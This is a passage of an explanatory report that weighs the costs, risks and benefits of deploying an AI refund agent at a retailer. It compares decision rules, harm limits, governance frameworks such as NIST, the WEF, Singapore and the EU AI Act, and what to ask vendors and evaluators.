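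Expected value works well for small, frequent losses, because good and bad months average out, but badly for losses that would ruin an organization. An organization following this rule would accept the one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of a $3 million leak in return for any saving above $3,000 a month, even though that chance adds up to 6% over five years.

A worst-case rule picks the option with the best low result, here the narrow, reviewed deployment, without requiring the retailer to estimate how likely each outcome is. But "worst" here means the end of a 95% bound, with each severe error costed at $5,000. If the retailer adds the $3 million leak, every option that gives the agent access to payment details has a terrible worst case, and the rule will always recommend keeping the staff. A less pessimistic version compares each option's largest possible regret, which is how much the retailer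 would lose by not having chosen the best alternative. This is $6,575 a month (17,675 − 11,100) for the narrow deployment and $4,182 (3,957 + 225) for reviewing all requests, so this version favours reviewing all requests.

The retailer could also set limits that apply however much money the agent saves. It might allow at most two severe errors a month to take effect and require an error bound for every kind of request the agent handles. Both unattended options fail. Reviewing all requests just meets the first limit if the vendor's overall bound is used, but fails the second because the untested tenth of requests has no bound. The narrow, reviewed deployment meets both limits, at 1.43 severe errors a month.

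A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to argue away when savings look attractive, but someone has to choose the number and may choose badly. A limit of one severe error a month would rule out every version of the agent, yet the retailer's staff may already send two customers' details to the wrong people each month. The limit would then keep the more dangerous arrangement in place. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation*, guidance for regulators of robots and autonomous systems, notes that autonomy can reduce the risks of a manual task as well as add new ones. Under this guidance, regulators should justify the trade-off and consider how uncertain the assessment is, but the section on practical guidance contains only "To be determined".

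The best approach for the retailer seems to be setting fixed limits for harms it couldn't repair or survive, comparing those limits with what its staff do now, and choosing by expected value among the options that pass. On the current evidence, that means having the AI system handle simple requests, with review.

### When more evidence is worth its cost

Further testing is useful only if some result would change the decision. A more precise success rate wouldn't justify letting the agent handle all requests unattended, because even at 88.25% success, ten severe errors would result in a loss of $32,325 for the month. A tighter bound on severe errors might change the decision about simple requests.

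Suppose the retailer wonders whether it could stop reviewing simple requests. It would save $7,500 in review costs and lose $2,400 to 160 more ordinary errors, a gain of $5,100 a month before severe errors. Since review stops 80% of severe errors, dropping it pays only if the agent makes fewer than

5,100 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 1.275

severe errors a month, or about one in 3,900 simple requests. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 11,800 clean runs. The vendor already has 2,100, and the other 9,700 would cost roughly $1,100 to $6,900 in computing at the prices used earlier, plus the time to check them. If the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the test will be clean, it can expect to gain up to $2,550 a month, so the test could pay for itself within a few months.

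But the retailer can get much of this evidence without paying for the test. Under the narrow deployment, staff already check 5,000 simple requests a month. Because they notice only 80% of errors, the retailer would need about two and a half months of clean results instead of two. The agent saves money during that time, so the retailer can learn more while deploying it. The retailer does have to keep measuring the share of errors staff catch, because results would also look clean if reviewers had stopped looking.

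### Harms to people who receive none of the benefit

The retailer's figure of $15 for an ordinary error depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose half of these errors are wrong payments that cost the retailer $30 each, and half are wrong refusals, which the retailer counts as costing nothing. The average is $15, but it leaves out the $30 that each wrongly refused customer loses.

With the agent handling all requests unattended, the retailer's best result was a gain of $17,675 a month, but about 590 customers would lose a total of $17,625 that month. If the retailer counts their losses, the net gain is $50. The narrow, reviewed deployment still produces a gain in every case, from $3,357 to $10,500, and wrongly refuses about 20 customers.

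Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide the harm completely. If the retailer counts the $30 it kept as a gain, that cancels out the customer's loss, so a wrong refusal doesn't change the total. An agent that treats everyone correctly and one that denies customers money they are owed would then both score zero.

An average can also hide who gets the errors. Under the narrow deployment, 40 of 5,000 customers (0.8%) experience an ordinary error. Suppose 500 of those customers write in a second language and 20 of the 40 errors fall on them. Their error rate is then 4%, nine times that of everyone else, but the monthly result stays the same. Errors may also affect people who aren't customers, such as a courier whom the agent wrongly blames for a missing parcel.

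Scoring methods have the same problem when they combine harms that have no price. SCSP, a US think tank, offers regulators paired tables of harms and benefits, each scored from 1 to 5, and leaves the weights to the user. Suppose one AI system scores 5 for harm to privacy and 1 in nine other categories, and another scores 2 in all ten. With equal weights, the first averages 1.4 and the second 2.0, so the system with the very high privacy risk looks safer. It looks worse only if privacy has more than three times the weight of each other category, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether it should.

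The wording of the scale can also distort a score. Read literally, SCSP's physical health table allows a system to get the top benefit score by giving sufficient warnings about its dangers, even if it improves nobody's health.

People who favour a single score can fairly reply that a manager eventually has to say yes or no, and that without a combined score the manager still weighs the numbers, but out of others' sight. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft that encourages organisations to state technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. These terms cover only effects on the organisation, so they leave out the harm to a customer who is wrongly refused and never complains.

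The retailer can calculate a combined figure as long as it also keeps separate figures for each group of people. It could refuse any deployment in which one group's error rate is more than twice the average, and give refused customers a quick way to reach someone who can pay them. Compensation works for a customer who has lost $30, but less well for one whose bank details have been emailed to a stranger.

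### How existing frameworks weigh benefits and risks

Several organisations have published procedures for making deployment decisions. One is *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under MAP 3.1, an organisation examines and documents a system's potential benefits, and under MAP 3.2 its potential costs, including non-monetary ones. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation then decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead.

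NIST provides no formula for moving between those steps. Elsewhere in the framework, it says that a deployment decision should weigh relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. However, MEASURE 2.6 sets the condition that the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. This comes close to applying a fixed limit and then judging the benefits, although each organisation chooses its own limit.

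In its companion playbook, NIST recommends comparing performance with a human baseline and using the cost of failures in go/no-go decisions. It also suggests narrowing the context in which a system operates, because a narrow task makes risks easier to identify and test. Its example is a chatbot with fixed templates, which is easier to assess than one that talks freely with the public. In the retailer's calculation, narrowing the agent's task to simple requests lowers the best reviewed result by $5,675 and raises the worst by $4,182.

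The Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* describes a more structured procedure from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation. It has 60 questions in eight steps, and the answers produce a profile of risks and benefits. The Lab reviewed several existing impact assessments, including Canada's and Ontario's, and concluded that they identify risks but do too little to measure benefits, leave out the people affected, and rely on general questions or companies' own claims instead of numerical tests of fairness. The Lab's framework covers these areas, but its scores have the weaknesses of any scoring scheme, and it focuses on housing, lending and insurance.

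The World Economic Forum's playbook treats the decision as an authorisation for one agent in one workflow, which suits the retailer better. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile records the agent's purpose, setting and permissions, the controls that enforce those permissions, the test evidence, the monitoring and the people who signed. Each action is permitted, conditional or prohibited. For the retailer, paying a simple refund would be conditional on approval, and changing a customer's bank details would be prohibited.

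Another question in the playbook is whether an agent is necessary. If someone can write down every step in advance, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. A good share of the simple requests might qualify, since a short program could check that the parcel has arrived and the receipt matches. The retailer should therefore compare the agent with that program as well as with its staff. If the program could capture most of the $11,100, the agent would add much less.

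Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), from the country's media development authority and the AI Verify Foundation, first asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance by restricting its tools, data and autonomy. It also asks them to choose the points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. The World Economic Forum reports that the framework's expectations also vary with the setting, particularly where no single party controls identity, permissions and oversight. A refund desk that exchanges messages with customers' agents is partly in that position.

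The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these with legal force. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, but not to assess whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could follow, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

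Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows developers to test certain high-risk systems on real people before release. Developers need an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An ordinary refund agent doesn't fall under the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it might if the retailer also used it to decide which customers could pay by instalments.

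*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring, including their impact assessments, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. The Act's original date for the real-world testing rules was August 2, 2026, and the postponement doesn't appear to have changed it.

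The evidence required before deployment varies a great deal:

| Framework | Main evidence before deployment |
|---|---|
| NIST | Tests in conditions like the intended setting, limits on how far the results generalise, and a list of risks that nobody can measure |
| Responsible AI Lab | Answers about data, algorithms, outputs, affected people and legal compliance, plus fairness metrics |
| World Economic Forum | A written case for the agent's value, repeatable results for the exact version, simulated attacks, and a shutdown that works |
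| Singapore's framework | An assessment of the use and its risks, limits on the agent's access, and tests before release |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | A description of the use, the people affected, the possible harms and the planned oversight |

None of these documents includes a trial showing that organisations that follow it make better decisions. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews for its profile, which it calls an early contribution. The Responsible AI Lab describes its first edition as a practical first step and reports no results. NIST is revising its framework. Europe's impact assessments aren't yet compulsory, so there is little experience with them to study.

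Researchers could feasibly run a trial in which two groups of managers receive the same file on an agent with a known record, but only one group uses a framework. They could then see which group rejected the bad deployments and accepted the good ones. Until somebody does this, the frameworks are most useful as checklists. The retailer could fill in the authorisation profile in a few days and attach its own calculation, since none of the frameworks would do that for it.

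### What to ask a developer or an outside evaluator

The retailer could calculate the narrow deployment only because the vendor supplied separate results for simple requests. If the vendor had reported just "90.2%, no severe errors", the retailer would have known neither the 96% nor the 2,100 runs. It should therefore ask for whatever would change a number in its calculation:

- the success rate and number of runs for each kind of request, including kinds that the vendor left out
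- the exact model, instructions, tools, time limit and scoring rule
- what counted as a severe error, how the vendor looked for them, and how many planted ones its checks found
- the full records of failed runs, with customers' details removed
- the risks that remain, and the uses for which the vendor advises against the agent
- a promise to give notice before any of this changes

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) supports the second request because it treats prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures. For the fifth request, the retailer can cite NIST's MANAGE 1.4, which calls for documenting the remaining risks to organisations that acquire a system and to its end users.

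If the vendor refuses to answer, the retailer can leave the number at its worst plausible value, as it did for the success rate on untested requests. This gives the vendor a reason to answer, and the retailer doesn't have to guess what the refusal means.

An outside evaluation may be more trustworthy, but the retailer first needs to know what it covered. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. A vendor could truthfully advertise an independent audit that examined its security paperwork and never ran the agent. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary of an audit's context, because governance frameworks often give little guidance on reporting audits. Canada's innovation department (ISED) similarly says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should provide enough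 information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

The retailer should also ask how much access the evaluator had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They are writing about dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, but an evaluator who had two days with a refund agent would face the same difficulty. A finding of no severe errors would then mostly reflect how little time the evaluator had to look for them.

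NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. The retailer can also check how independent an evaluation was by asking who paid for it, who chose the tests, and whether the developer could stop publication. In September 2026, six large AI companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. That work may reveal problems with a model, but it won't test the model on the retailer's refund requests.

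The results of even a thorough, independent evaluation may not apply to the retailer's requests. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their workshop report, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, that many existing practices are poorly suited to agents.

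An evaluator also has to look for the right harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. An evaluator paid by the vendor will naturally look for errors that cost the vendor's clients money. The retailer should ask how many customers the agent wrongly refused and, if nobody counted them, have the evaluator count them from the records.
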